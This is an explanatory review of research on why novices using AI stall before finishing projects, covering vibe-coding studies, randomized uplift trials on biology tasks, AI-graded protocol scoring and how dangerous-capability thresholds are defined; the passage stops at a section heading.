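# Why AI-assisted novices stall between prototype and finished artifact

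## What it means for a novice to finish a project with AI

AI systems let people without training produce a first version of many things within minutes, such as an app, a research plan or a set of laboratory instructions. Turning that version into something that works takes more steps, and many people stop before finishing them. Researchers have studied where and why people stop in software, biology and computer security. Their findings matter to anyone who hopes to build something without hiring an expert, and they matter for safety because the same AI systems could help someone make a weapon or break into a network.

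### Prototype, working product and product in use

Software offers the most familiar case. Chervonyi's *I Built 12 Apps With AI* describes how a marketer who cannot write code made twelve small programs over a few months. One was a pricing calculator built with Lovable, a service that turns a written description into an app. The calculator ran perfectly in the preview window, where Lovable shows an app to the person making it. Chervonyi needed to put it on a personal web domain to show a client, but never managed to.

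Three states of a project are easy to confuse. A *prototype* shows what a product would do. It may run, but nobody has checked that it does the whole job. A *working product* passes a test that someone set before seeing the result. A *product in use* does the job for other people, in conditions its maker does not control. Chervonyi's standard for use is that a stranger can open the link and the app still works the next day.

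Whether the calculator counts as finished depends on the test. Lovable gave it a public address on Lovable's own domain, so a lenient judge could call it published, but Chervonyi calls it dead. The post is also one person's recollection, and its author has ties to a tool that handles this step. It is evidence that a person can stall there, but little evidence of how many do.

In Stack Overflow's *A new worst coder has entered the chat* (2026), a writer who cannot code stalled earlier, and then got further. Ten minutes after a one-line request, the writer had a prototype of an app for reviewing bad bathrooms, with a rating scale and pages to click through, but it could not save reviews. After about 45 minutes of pasting error messages back to the AI system, and more rounds of changes, the app worked and coworkers began to post reviews. A colleague then noticed that nothing protected the stored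 data. The app would have passed a test of whether people could post reviews, but failed a test of whether it was safe to let them.

In *Lost in Code Generation*, Cito and Bork (2025) call such software "demo-complete" but "engineering-incomplete", and they explain persuasively why novices miss the gap. Engineers who built prototypes in the past generally knew which corners they had cut. A novice does not know what to look for, so a program seems correct because it runs and sturdy because it looks professional. Their example is a non-technical founder who launched an online service with paying customers. The service slowed as more people used it, and attackers found ways to use it without a subscription. Cito and Bork present this as an anecdote, but it is enough to show that a product can still fail once people are using it.

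Some novices do finish. *Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* (2026) follows a non-programmer who had taken an online course in Google's AI tools. Working in Romanian and without expert help, she wrote the specification for an app to manage school trips, had the AI system build it, tested it and got its faults corrected. A step that stopped one beginner may also be easy for a later one as the tools improve. *I ‘vibe coded’ an app in a single weekend*, published by Tom's Guide, reports that many of the journalist's early projects never left her own machine, then lists services that now put an app online at the press of a button.

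### Turning "finished" into a number

Stories like these cannot show whether AI made the difference, because nobody knows what the same people would have managed without it. Researchers run trials to find out, and they use a few specific terms to describe them.

A *novice* is a person with little or no training in the field of the task, but studies differ on how little. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, studied people who reported little to no experience with complex biological experiments, including students of English and philosophy. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited people with minimal laboratory experience, though half came from biological fields. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies the word to anyone with "a basic relevant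 technical background". *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, also requires some minimal education in a relevant science. A philosophy student with no science background would therefore be a novice for Zhang and colleagues but would have too little background to count as one for OpenAI. Because the definitions differ this much, results from one group of novices may not hold for another.

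*Uplift* is how much better people do with AI than a *control group* does without it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models, describes the usual arrangement, in which one group can use AI tools and the control group has only basic internet access. A randomized trial assigns people to these groups by chance, so any differences between the groups at the start are due to luck.

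Keeping AI away from the control group has become difficult. Search engines now show AI-written answers above their results, and participants can consult a chatbot at home. This exposure tends to shrink the measured difference between the groups, which hides part of any real effect. Zhang and colleagues told their control group to use a search view without AI summaries, which blocks only one of several sources of AI help.

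The word "uplift" also implies that AI helps. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends the neutral term "treatment effect" because access to AI can leave performance unchanged or make it worse. "Uplift" is the established term in work on dangerous capabilities, and it works as long as readers understand that it can be zero or negative.

The *risk ratio* is the success rate with AI divided by the success rate without it, so a value of 1 means no difference. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes this kind of ratio as the main measure of harmful uplift and extends it to other outcomes, such as quality scores. If nobody succeeds at a task without AI and some people succeed with it, the ratio is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat that as a warning that a model has given people an entirely new ability.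 In a small trial the warning can be false, because a control group of ten may have no successes by chance. The ratio also does not show how common success is. A rise from 1 in 100 to 2 in 100 and a rise from 40 in 100 to 80 in 100 both give a risk ratio of 2, so studies need to report the counts as well.

Trials usually record many outcomes, and with enough of them one will favor AI by chance. Researchers guard against this by declaring a *primary endpoint* beforehand, the one outcome they will use to answer the main question. Hong and colleagues chose completion of three laboratory tasks that together make up the core of a longer workflow.

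Some researchers doubt that a single yes-or-no outcome is worth the effort to measure. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), written after a trial run with volunteers, argues that such studies should describe how AI changes people's behavior and give up on formal statistical tests. Close description is probably the best way to learn why someone got stuck, but finding out whether more people finish still requires counting them.

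Milestones and proxies are two other measures, and neither shows that a novice has finished. A *milestone* is a partial result on the way to the finished product, such as the app saving its first review. Researchers record it separately because it shows that part of the work is done. A *proxy* is an easier measure used in place of the finished product, such as a quiz score or a written plan. Someone who does well on a proxy may have done none of the work, so the proxy is informative only if high scorers also tend to finish.

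Proxies are tempting because they are inexpensive and easy to grade. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns that AI can raise proxy scores through fluent or lengthy writing alone, without improving the ability researchers care about.

Vaccaro and colleagues use "proxy" in another sense, to mean a harmless task that stands in for a dangerous one. No ethical study can ask volunteers to build a weapon, so some substitution is unavoidable. They suggest checking a proxy by how well it predicts performance on similar tasks, for example by requiring it to explain more than a quarter of the variation in new results. This substitution is a separate decision from replacing a product with a plan, since researchers can choose a harmless project and still require participants to finish it.

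### Why the stages multiply

Most projects consist of stages that a person must pass in order. *End-to-end success* means completing every required stage, so that the final product passes a test that the researchers fixed in advance. The *stage success rate* is the share of people who pass a stage among those who reached it. The two are linked by a simple identity:

End-to-end success rate = (stage 1 rate) × (stage 2 rate) × … × (final stage rate)

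Suppose 800 people start a project with four stages, and half of those who reach each stage pass it. Then 400 pass the first stage, 200 the second, 100 the third and 50 the fourth. About 6% of the starters finish, even though each stage has a 50% pass rate. For half of the starters to finish, each stage would need a pass rate of about 84%.

If AI raises the first stage from 50% to 90% and does nothing for the other three, the outcome depends on who the extra people are.

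| Situation | Start | Pass stage 1 | Pass stage 2 | Pass stage 3 | Finish | End-to-end rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 800 | 400 | 200 | 100 | 50 | 6.25% |
| With AI, extra people do as well as the rest later on | 800 | 720 | 360 | 180 | 90 | 11.25% |
| With AI, extra people all fail stage 2 | 800 | 720 | 200 | 100 | 50 | 6.25% |

In the middle row, the risk ratio is 1.8 at the first stage and still 1.8 at the end, yet nearly nine in ten people fail to finish. In the bottom row, AI helps 320 more people pass the first stage, but all of them stop at the next, so the finishing rate does not change. The stage 2 rate drops from 50% to 28% because the group reaching that stage is weaker, not because AI made the stage harder. A study that measured only the first milestone would report the same large benefit in both cases.

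The end-to-end rate also cannot exceed the success rate of the hardest stage. With three stages at 90% and one at 5%, fewer than 4% of people finish, and making the three easy stages perfect raises that only to 5%. Raising the hard stage to 50% instead brings it to 36%. Help therefore raises the finishing rate most at the stage where most people fail, and a large gain at another stage may barely change it. Low finishing rates also leave a trial with few successes to compare, which reduces its *statistical power*, the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect is real.

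The identity is exact when researchers follow the same people from start to finish. It still holds when people make repeated attempts, provided that a stage counts as passed once any attempt succeeds. It becomes unreliable when the rates come from different groups or from expert guesses, but risk modelers often have nothing better. For example, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) splits attacks into steps and estimates a probability of success for each.

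*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) shows how much such estimates can differ. For one type of network attack, multiplying the estimates for each phase gives a completion rate of about 8%, while a direct estimate for the whole chain, based on test results, gives 60%. The paper does not resolve this sevenfold difference. Observed counts from complete attempts are more trustworthy than a figure obtained by multiplying guesses for each phase.

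### What a good draft means for dangerous capabilities

AI companies decide how strictly to guard a model partly by what it would let a novice do, and they define this in terms of results. OpenAI's "High" threshold in biology and chemistry concerns help that enables novices "to create known biological or chemical threats", measured against the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) refers to significantly helping people with basic technical backgrounds to "create/obtain and deploy" such weapons. A convincing written plan does not meet either description, though it may be a step toward both.

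Readily available tests measure something closer to the plan than to the finished project. Luca Righetti, writing for the evaluation organization METR, recalls that by early 2025 an OpenAI model had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. It was still unknown whether a novice could use such a model to carry out laboratory work. Righetti then helped run the trial by Hong and colleagues, which found signs that AI helped with individual steps but no significant effect on end-to-end success.

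One possible reason is *tacit knowledge*, know-how that people gain by practice and struggle to pass on in words. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) compares written instructions to a recipe book, which does not make its reader a great chef. It also reports that the AI systems in the trial often gave wrong advice, so in some cases the instructions themselves were at fault. Better models can correct bad advice quickly, but a novice's lack of practical skill may take longer to fix.

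Mistaking a draft for a finished product exaggerates the danger, but treating a low finishing rate as proof of safety is at least as serious a mistake. If AI has already made most stages easy and one hard stage keeps the finishing rate low, a single improvement at that stage can multiply the number of people who finish, as the increase from under 4% to 36% showed.

People outside a trial may also have skills or resources that its participants lacked. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) notes that lone actors remain limited by expertise and physical execution, while organized groups can pool skills and infrastructure. In terms of the identity, a group can give each stage to the member best at it. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* likewise describes physical access to laboratories and materials as a barrier, but not an absolute one.

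For these reasons, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* recommends measuring information gathering, planning, troubleshooting, physical execution and recovery from failure separately. It also advises against directly comparing uplift figures from written tests with those from laboratory work. The cases below follow that advice and cover only study designs and results, not laboratory procedures, attack techniques or ways around safeguards.

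## Non-programmers building software with AI

Nobody has reliably counted how many non-programmers finish the apps they start with AI. In the two partial counts that exist, one from a company that hosts such apps and one from a programming contest, well under half of the projects reached the public or the judges. Researchers know more about what goes wrong along the way, though they have mostly studied programmers, students or their own attempts.

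### How many projects go online

Questera's *State of Vibe Coding 2026* (2026) summarizes data from Greta.sh, a service that turns written descriptions into apps. "Vibe coding" means building software by telling an AI system what to change and judging the result by running it, without reading the code. About 39% of all apps ever built on Greta.sh reached a public web address. The share was about 34% for apps from February to August 2026, which the company attributes to those apps having had less time to get there.

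This is company data from a post that also advertises the service, and the company gives rates without the underlying counts. The 39% is also a share of apps, not people. Greta.sh reports a little over 3.4 apps per account, which works out to about 1.3 published apps per account. That average is equally consistent with nearly everyone publishing something and with a few enthusiasts publishing dozens of apps while most people publish none. Many first projects are to-do lists and portfolio pages, and someone who builds one to try out the service has not failed by leaving it offline. Some users are presumably programmers, and a public address does not show that an app works.

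*Code for All* (Chen, Cao et al., 2026) describes a month-long online contest in which participants had to build a web app using only AI-generated code, with no editing by hand. Of the 184 one- or two-person teams that registered, 40 (22%) submitted a valid project. The judges gave 11 of those projects fewer than 80 points, a band the paper describes as partial implementations and early prototypes. The other 29 teams, about one in six of those registered, scored 80 or more.

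Participants reported about two years of programming experience on average, so they were not mostly beginners. Many registrants came to the introductory sessions but submitted nothing, so some of the missing teams probably never started a project. Teams that chose to build an app ready for public use averaged 84.5 points, with scores from 46 to 95, while teams that chose a simple page with working buttons or forms averaged 77.6. More experienced teams probably picked the harder task.

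### The "70%" remark

People often say that AI gets non-programmers 70% of the way to finished software before they stall. *Beyond Vibe Coding* (Osmani, 2025) credits the remark to Peter Yang, who wrote on X "as a non-engineer" and found the last 30% frustrating. Osmani, who works on developer tools at Google, had already spread it in his essay *The 70% problem* at the end of 2024.

Osmani's essay describes how non-engineers get stuck. Someone asks the AI system to fix a small bug, the fix breaks something else, and the next request creates two more problems. An experienced developer can work out the cause, but a non-engineer can only keep asking the AI for fixes. Osmani also argues that AI tools help experienced developers more than beginners, because experienced developers know how to correct what the tools produce.

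All of this comes from watching people work, and the 70% is an impression, not a measurement. It is also unclear what the figure is a share of. In Osmani's book, it has become the share of requirements that a first solution covers, and it applies to "many developers", not just non-engineers. In an interview for Zed's *AI's 70% Problem* (2025), it is the share of a solution that AI can produce quickly, leaving security and unusual cases unfinished. DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University, repeats the figure as a "common refrain" but cites only Osmani's essay.

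Programmers readily estimate their progress as a percentage. In *Vibe coding*, Sarkar and Drosos (2025) analyzed about eight and a half hours of video of programmers working with AI tools. One was satisfied with getting "80% of the way", and another judged an unfinished app to be "80 or 90%" of the way to a working version, though neither had a list of requirements to count against.

Even if the 70% figure were correct, we could not infer from it how many people finish, because one hard step in the remaining 30% could stop most of them. The useful part of Osmani's essay is the claim that things break when people try to change a first version, which researchers have since tested.

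### What breaks after the first version

In January 2026 DAPLab published the results of building more than 15 apps with five tools (Claude, Cline, Cursor, V0 and Replit). The researchers added features step by step, tested the important functions and recorded every failure. They sorted hundreds of failures into nine patterns. Because researchers did the building, the results show what the tools got wrong as of November 2025, but not whether a novice would have noticed the failures or given up.

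DAPLab singles out three patterns. One concerns *business logic*, the rules an app must follow. In a shopping app, the researchers wanted 10% off any order over $40, but a tool might instead take 10% off each item over $40. A customer buying a $30 item and a $20 item should pay $45, but the app would charge $50. The app does not crash, and the total looks reasonable to anyone who does not work it out by hand.

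Error handling caused similar trouble. In a journal app, a user clicks a button to get an AI-written summary, and the request fails. The code catches the error and records it in a developer console, a panel that most non-programmers never open. The screen keeps showing "Generating…", so the user cannot tell whether the app is slow or broken and has no error message to paste into the AI system.

The third pattern is that the tools made more mistakes as a project gained files, changing the wrong component or leaving a change half done. This pattern is the closest match to Osmani's account, and it could explain why a project that went well for an hour starts to go badly without its maker doing anything differently.

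The other six patterns vary a lot in how easily a beginner could spot them:

- A calendar that should form a grid appears as a single column. Anyone can see this and complain about it in plain words.
- A to-do list ends up in the wrong order after the user drags an item.
- An app looks up a record with the wrong identification number, so it cannot retrieve the data.
- A tool makes up a placeholder for the key that an outside service requires, and the app shows a stock sentence where the real answer should be.
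- An app gives ordinary users information from private files meant for administrators.
- The same code appears in several places, which does no harm until someone has to change it and misses a copy.

DAPLab argues that the silent failures are the critical ones, which seems especially true for novices. A beginner can see a misplaced button and ask the AI to fix it, but a wrong price or an open database can stay in the app until a customer or an attacker finds it. DAPLab reports which patterns it saw in which tools but gives no failure rates, so it is unclear how often a typical project runs into them.

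Some of the failures from 2025 were more basic. *Vibe Coding Failures* (Sweigart, 2025) is a programmer's list of eight small programs that ChatGPT 5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 failed to build for someone acting as though they could not code. For example, requests for pinball kept producing something closer to Pong. The list leaves out successful attempts, and the models it describes are now more than a year old.

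*FlowCheck* (2026) used a stricter design and newer tools. The researchers built four apps with each of three systems: Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V3 and Lovable, the app builder that Chervonyi used for the pricing calculator. Each app went through four stages: a first version, an added feature, a reorganization of the code and a change to an existing feature. The researchers wrote down what they expected before generating anything, then checked the code after each stage. They found 23 distinct failures, with at least one in every app and every system. They set the wording of all the requests in advance, so the count does not show how many failures would have disappeared if someone had asked for a repair.

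A real non-programmer's project had the same kinds of faults. The teacher in *Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* had her school-trip app after about seven minutes, and putting it online took about three more, but testing it then took more than 24 hours. In the app's table of totals for each trip, the column headings had shifted by one place, so the numbers appeared under the wrong labels. The app enforced its limit on birth dates when users picked a date from the calendar, but not when they typed one in. It also accepted a school trip dated in the year 1.

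The paper presents this as proof that non-programmers can get the apps they need without expert help, but the teacher's co-author, a database specialist, added four technical requirements to her specification and did part of the testing. The faults remain and are to be sent to Google's tool for a later version. The specialist built a comparable app with conventional software in about four hours.

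### How people respond when something breaks

Few studies compare beginners with experts directly. *Vibe Coding in Software Development* (2026), a review of 144 sources, examined whom vibe coding is for. It found that 78% of the sources discuss novices or non-programmers, but it reports no findings on how these groups differ from experts.

In *From Prompting to Verification*, Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe (2026) surveyed 54 people without programming training, 54 who had done tutorials, courses or small projects, and 54 professionals. All of them already used AI to write code. The untrained group was more likely than the other two to report giving up on debugging because they could not understand the AI's code. It was also the only group in which anyone reported never checking code before using it, while about 45% of the professionals reported always checking.

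The groups did not differ in how flawed they thought AI-generated code was. This complicates Cito and Bork's explanation that novices miss problems because they do not know what to look for. The untrained people in the survey knew that code can look correct and hide deeper faults, but they lacked a way to find and fix those faults. A warning label on the app builder would not give them a way to do so.

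The groups also reported similar rates of abandoning a task when the code became too messy. This doesn't show that beginners finish as often as professionals, because professionals were much more likely to use vibe coding for their jobs (69%, against 28% of the untrained group) and so were probably attempting harder things. Fawzy and colleagues also surveyed only people who vibe code, so they may have missed those who tried it once and quit. Respondents were also inconsistent about which group they belonged to. Of the 96 whose answers could be matched over four weeks, 25 described their own experience differently the second time.

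Once Fawzy and colleagues accounted for how much people used AI tools and how much they coded without them, a person's group no longer predicted how they handled errors. People who coded more without AI checked AI-generated code more often and relied less on asking the AI again. In an earlier classroom study, described in *Can you feel the vibes?* (2025), less experienced students similarly sent more requests, while advanced students more often reviewed and changed the code.

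*Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency* (Thorgeirsson, Weidmann and Su, 2026) tested whether programming knowledge still helps when users can't see the code. In a laboratory, 100 university students who had taken an introductory computing course attempted three app-building tasks under time pressure, on a platform that hid the code and ran on Claude Sonnet 4. The average score was 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the best was 0.83, so nobody produced everything the tasks required.

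Students who did better on a test of computing knowledge built better apps. The correlation was 0.39, so differences in knowledge account for about 15% of the differences in app scores. Writing skill had a weaker correlation, at 0.29. Once the researchers controlled for general reasoning ability, computing knowledge still correlated with app scores (0.28), but the correlation with writing skill was no longer statistically significant. Students who used AI systems more often scored somewhat lower, which surprised the researchers.

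Since no student could read or edit the code, knowledge must have helped in some other way. Perhaps students who know how programs work describe what they want more completely, or know better what to test. Either would help trained people even when the AI system writes every line. Most of the variation had other causes, though, so an untrained person is far from certain to do worse.

### Consultants doing data science

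The most rigorous evidence on people working outside their own skills comes from a randomized trial at Boston Consulting Group, reported in *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*. Wiles, Krayer and colleagues gave consultants data science work that the firm would normally assign to a specialist. Most of the consultants reported no coding experience.

One group received ChatGPT with GPT-4 and 20 minutes of training. The control group received 20 minutes of training on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and other public resources. Each person then had 90 minutes for each of two tasks, chosen at random from a coding task, a statistics task and a prediction task. The researchers had designed the tasks so that ChatGPT could not solve them alone. They compared the results with those of the firm's own data scientists, who worked without AI.

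The consultants with ChatGPT scored 49 percentage points higher than the control group in coding, 20 points higher in statistics and 17 points higher in prediction. Those who already had some coding skill did as well as the data scientists on the coding and statistics tasks. A large gap remained in prediction, and Wiles and colleagues rejected the hypothesis that the ChatGPT group as a whole performed as well as the data scientists.

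After the tasks, all participants answered technical questions on similar topics without ChatGPT. The researchers found no evidence that the ChatGPT group did better. They compare the AI to an exoskeleton, which makes people stronger only while they wear it. The ChatGPT group was also worse than the control group at guessing which problems ChatGPT could solve. This could matter more than the missing knowledge for someone working alone, because a person who overestimates the tool has less reason to check its work or ask for help.

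These are large gains, but Wiles and colleagues gave participants individual pieces of a data science project that someone else had already defined, and did not test whether anyone could complete a whole project. Many people also left before the end. The paper's abstract gives 573 participants, while its text describes 986 who took part and 487 who submitted work. Dropout this high can distort a comparison if struggling people leave one group more often than the other. GPT-4 is also far behind current models. A newer model could probably do much of this work alone, so a repeat of the trial would mostly measure whether people hand over the task and accept the answer.

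### More code than releases

Programmers' work can also get held up later, after AI speeds up the start. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers who did not, and counted their commits, which are saved sets of changes to a project.

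Tools that complete lines of code raised the number of commits by 40%. Adding agents that write code alongside the programmer brought the increase to 140%, and agents that work alone brought it to 180%. Projects and releases grew much less. Developers with AI started 50% more projects and put out 30% more releases, according to Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity*, a September 2026 article for the MIT Sloan School of Management.

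Comparing 180% with 30% slightly overstates the drop. Demirer and colleagues did not estimate how the agents that work alone affect releases, because those agents cannot release software themselves. Even compared with the 140% for the other tools, though, most of the gain disappears before release.

Demirer and colleagues explain this with a weak-link model, in which the slow human steps limit the output however fast the other steps become. They estimate an *elasticity of substitution* of 0.25 between AI and human effort. This number describes how easily one can replace the other: at 0 they cannot replace each other at all, and the higher the number, the more interchangeable they are. An example shows how strong a limit 0.25 is. In the standard formula, if both kinds of effort count equally, output is

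Y = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where A is AI effort, H is human effort and both start at 1. Doubling the AI effort while the human effort stays the same raises output by 21%. Unlimited AI effort raises it by only 26%. The equal weights are an assumption made here for simplicity, but the low ceiling is typical of an elasticity this far below 1.

A released app may go unused. Demirer and colleagues found a moderate increase in new apps in four large app stores but no increase in total use. Eastwood reports that downloads and user reviews did not rise along with the number of new apps.

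These figures describe programmers in general, and some of the human steps are different for a beginner. Developers at a company wait for colleagues to review their changes. A non-programmer working alone can skip that wait, but has nobody to catch mistakes before customers do.

### Novices who finished, and what newer agents change

One entrant in Chen and colleagues' contest finished despite having no coding experience. Working alone with ChatGPT, this person built MoodBloom, a mood journal that saves entries and loads them on the next visit. The entrant also put MoodBloom online, although the rules did not require it, by following ChatGPT's instructions. The judges gave it 16.33 out of 20 for functionality.

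MoodBloom closely resembled an app that the organizers had demonstrated in a workshop. It also stored its entries in the user's browser, so it needed no server, accounts or shared database, and many of the problems DAPLab saw could not occur. Choosing a project with few stages is a good way to finish one, but finishing it is little evidence of whether the same person could have built an online shop.

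*LearnAI* (2026), a report on a university program that tutors people in using AI, describes a master's student in education who had no coding background and at first felt overwhelmed. Her tutors started her on Lovable and gradually moved her to the tools that programmers use. After more than ten sessions, she could combine the tools herself, and she built the materials for a conference talk on her own. In another case, a secretary told the program that her son, an advertising student, attended one session and then built his own website and apps.

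Most of these people had human help as well as AI. The contest entrant had a worked example, the master's student had tutors, and the teacher had a database specialist. These cases are therefore weak evidence about what a novice can do with only a chatbot.

Newer agents take over some of the steps where earlier beginners stopped. Chen and colleagues note that tools such as Claude Code can read a whole project, run tests and apply fixes repeatedly while the user mostly supervises. The writer in Stack Overflow's story spent about 45 minutes pasting error messages back to the AI system, work that such an agent can do by itself. Publishing has also become easier, as the teacher's three minutes show, at least for people who accept the platform's own hosting. *Shift-Up* (2026) describes a developer who got an app online with Lovable in a couple of requests but left it as a prototype, partly because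 moving it elsewhere would have meant changing tools.

Someone still has to decide what the app should do and notice when it does something else. Agents can help by writing tests and trying out the app, but they need a description of correct behavior. The teacher's app let her add the same trip twice because she and her co-author had deliberately left the rule against duplicates out of her specification, to see whether the tool would add it.

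It is too early to tell how much the newer agents raise the share of non-programmers who finish. The consultants used GPT-4, the students used a version of Claude from May 2025, and DAPLab tested the tools of November 2025. Greta.sh's more recent figures show no jump. In each month from February to August 2026 for which the company considers the data mature, 27% to 38% of new apps went online. However, the later apps have had less time to go online, which could hide an improvement.

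## Novices answering biology questions and writing protocols

AI helps novices a lot when the task is to produce an answer or a document. In two studies of biology tasks, novices with AI did several times as well as novices with only the internet, and in one study they often outscored trained biologists. Both results are for written work, which is only part of most biology projects.

### Eight sets of biology tasks

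Zhang and colleagues, from the AI company Scale AI, the biosecurity organization SecureBio and two universities, gave novices eight sets of biosecurity-related tasks. Participants did all the work on computers (*in silico*). Ten people, most with backgrounds in subjects such as English or film, answered six sets of questions over two months, alternating between using AI and working without it. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program in Python, did two sets of longer coding and design tasks. Most did one task, either with AI or without it. Time limits ranged from 90 minutes for many of the questions to 13 hours for the longest task.

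People with AI could consult several leading models of mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and compare their answers. Zhang and colleagues report that people with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as the control group, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) from 2.63 to 6.87. After statistical adjustment, accuracy was about 5% without AI and over 17% with it. Both figures are low because the questions are hard. In three of the question sets, a person had to select every correct statement from a list, and a single mistake made the whole answer wrong.

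The table gives average scores for five of the question sets. A dash means the researchers either showed the score only in a chart or did not collect it.

| Question set | Novices, internet only | Novices with AI | Experts, internet only | AI models alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% | – |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% | 41.1% (average model) |
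| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | – | 25.3% | 32.5% | 49.2% (best model) |
| LAB-Bench | – | 42.2% | – | 60.5% (best model) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | – | 27.8% | – | 21.1% (best model) |

Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four question sets with expert scores, but the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the novices had at least 90. The comparison shows that a novice with AI and plenty of time can do better on these questions than an expert working fairly quickly, even if the novice's degree is in English.

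The same ten people answered all six question sets, each working both with and without AI, so differences in general ability mostly cancel out. Differences in skill with AI remain, and a few unusually good or bad chatbot users could noticeably change the result. Some participants had experience testing AI models or writing instructions for them, so they may have been better at using AI than most novices would be.

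### Why the models often did better alone

On most of the sets, the best AI model working alone scored higher than novices using AI. The gap was widest in molecular biology, where the model got about twice as many questions right. A novice could have matched a model's score by pasting in each question and copying the answer, so the novices must have lost points in how they used the AI.

Novices may have scored below the best model partly because they chose the wrong one. The "best" model was identified by its score afterward, so novices couldn't have known which it would be. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, they did as well as the average model. They may also have rejected correct answers. According to the researchers' analysis of participants' notes, 83% of those with AI tried to check what it told them, and about half were unsure which model to believe when answers differed. People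 who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. That could be partly because people defer more on easy questions, but it makes sense that a novice who overrules a model that is better at biology will often be wrong.

The percentages from the notes are rough because an AI system did the labeling. It applied the label "LLM refusal" to 22% of the control group, who had no AI model that could refuse them. The study's finding that nearly 90% of participants with AI had little difficulty with the models' safeguards relies on the same labeling. That figure counts everyone whose notes did not mention a struggle, which is weaker evidence than asking each person directly.

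On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, novices by contrast outscored even the best model. Zhang and colleagues suggest that going back and forth with a model is especially valuable on open-ended questions. A simpler explanation may be that the set had only 18 questions and a few participants found some of them posted online in full, which led the researchers to stop collecting data for it early. The result is too shaky to show that novices add something the models lack.

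These novices were not very good at *elicitation*, which means getting a model to give the best help it can. Righetti notes in an essay for METR that such trials measure the combined effect of a model's capability and people's skill in using it. People can take a long time to learn to use a model well, and outside developers may need months to build tools that get more out of it. A trial held soon after a model's release can therefore underestimate what people will later do with the same model.

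Scale AI concludes in its summary of the study that risk depends on how people use a model as well as on the model's capability. This is true of the scores the study recorded. But when the product is text, novices can avoid weakening the model's answer by copying it whole. The model's own score is therefore a better guide than the novices' score for a cautious estimate of what novices could produce on tasks like these. Models have also improved much since mid-2025, which raises the score novices could get by copying. In a laboratory project, novices still have to do their share of the physical work, however good the model's answer is.

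### When both groups had the right paper

AI did not help on the longest task, a virology design exercise in six parts. The control group scored 58% and the group with AI scored 53%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. On one coding task, by contrast, the control group scored 17% and the group with AI scored 78%.

Before the design exercise, the researchers gave both groups a published paper describing the method they needed. Zhang and colleagues think this removed much of what AI could have contributed, because participants had to read the right source but didn't have to find it. One participant without AI wrote afterwards that the documentation was clear and that AI seemed less necessary here than on tasks that required a lot of searching.

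This explanation is plausible, but the researchers didn't test it by running the exercise without the paper. Only about 15 people across the two groups did the task, so the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit from AI. AI also made no difference on another coding task, where participants weren't given a helpful paper and both groups scored zero.

If the explanation is right, the size of the uplift depends heavily on what resources the control group has. AI would help a novice who lacks the right source, and would otherwise spend hours looking for it, much more than one who already has it. The 4.16 figure comes from people who mostly had to find their own sources, so it could be too high for someone with good documents or a knowledgeable friend.

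### Writing a laboratory protocol

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has studied a task closer to laboratory work, writing *protocols* (step-by-step instructions for an experiment). AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, found that non-experts who used leading AI models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for a virology procedure compared with non-experts who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

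A protocol counts as "feasible" if it scores at least 5 on a 0-to-10 scale that AISI developed, which Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink explain in *Long-Form Tasks*. Experts write down what a protocol must contain to earn each score, and every score includes all the requirements of the scores below it. An AI grader works its way up the list and stops at the first requirement the protocol fails to meet. A protocol that scores below 5 lacks something essential and would not work if someone followed it. Above that threshold, higher scores mean a better chance of success.

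This is much stricter than giving marks for good parts. If two protocols both lack something needed for a score of 3, both get a 2, even if one would have reached 8 with that single gap filled. The rubric is similar in this way to a test of end-to-end success, except that it tests a description of the project. AISI records partial credit separately, which shows how close a failed protocol came.

The grader can score protocols too high. Pencharz and colleagues describe a trial run on a harmless plant-engineering task, in which experts regraded a small sample of AI-written protocols that the grader had rated feasible. The experts lowered the scores of more than 70%, often because the grader had accepted a generic component where the rubric required a named one. The importance of that requirement is debatable, and the researchers treated the disagreement as a reason to revise the rubric.

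If an AI grader is equally generous to everyone, both groups' success rates will look too high, but the comparison between them may still be roughly right. The bigger worry is that fluent writing alone could raise the scores of people with AI and exaggerate the uplift.

AISI checked some of the scores by having selected protocols carried out in a *wet lab*, where people handle biological material. It describes both the rubric and this check as ways of assessing AI-generated protocols. AISI probably scored the non-experts' protocols the same way, but it does not report that anyone tried them in a lab. The check supports the claim that a high-scoring protocol can work, but it does not show how many of the non-experts' protocols would have worked or whether the people who wrote them could have followed them.

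### Odds are not probabilities

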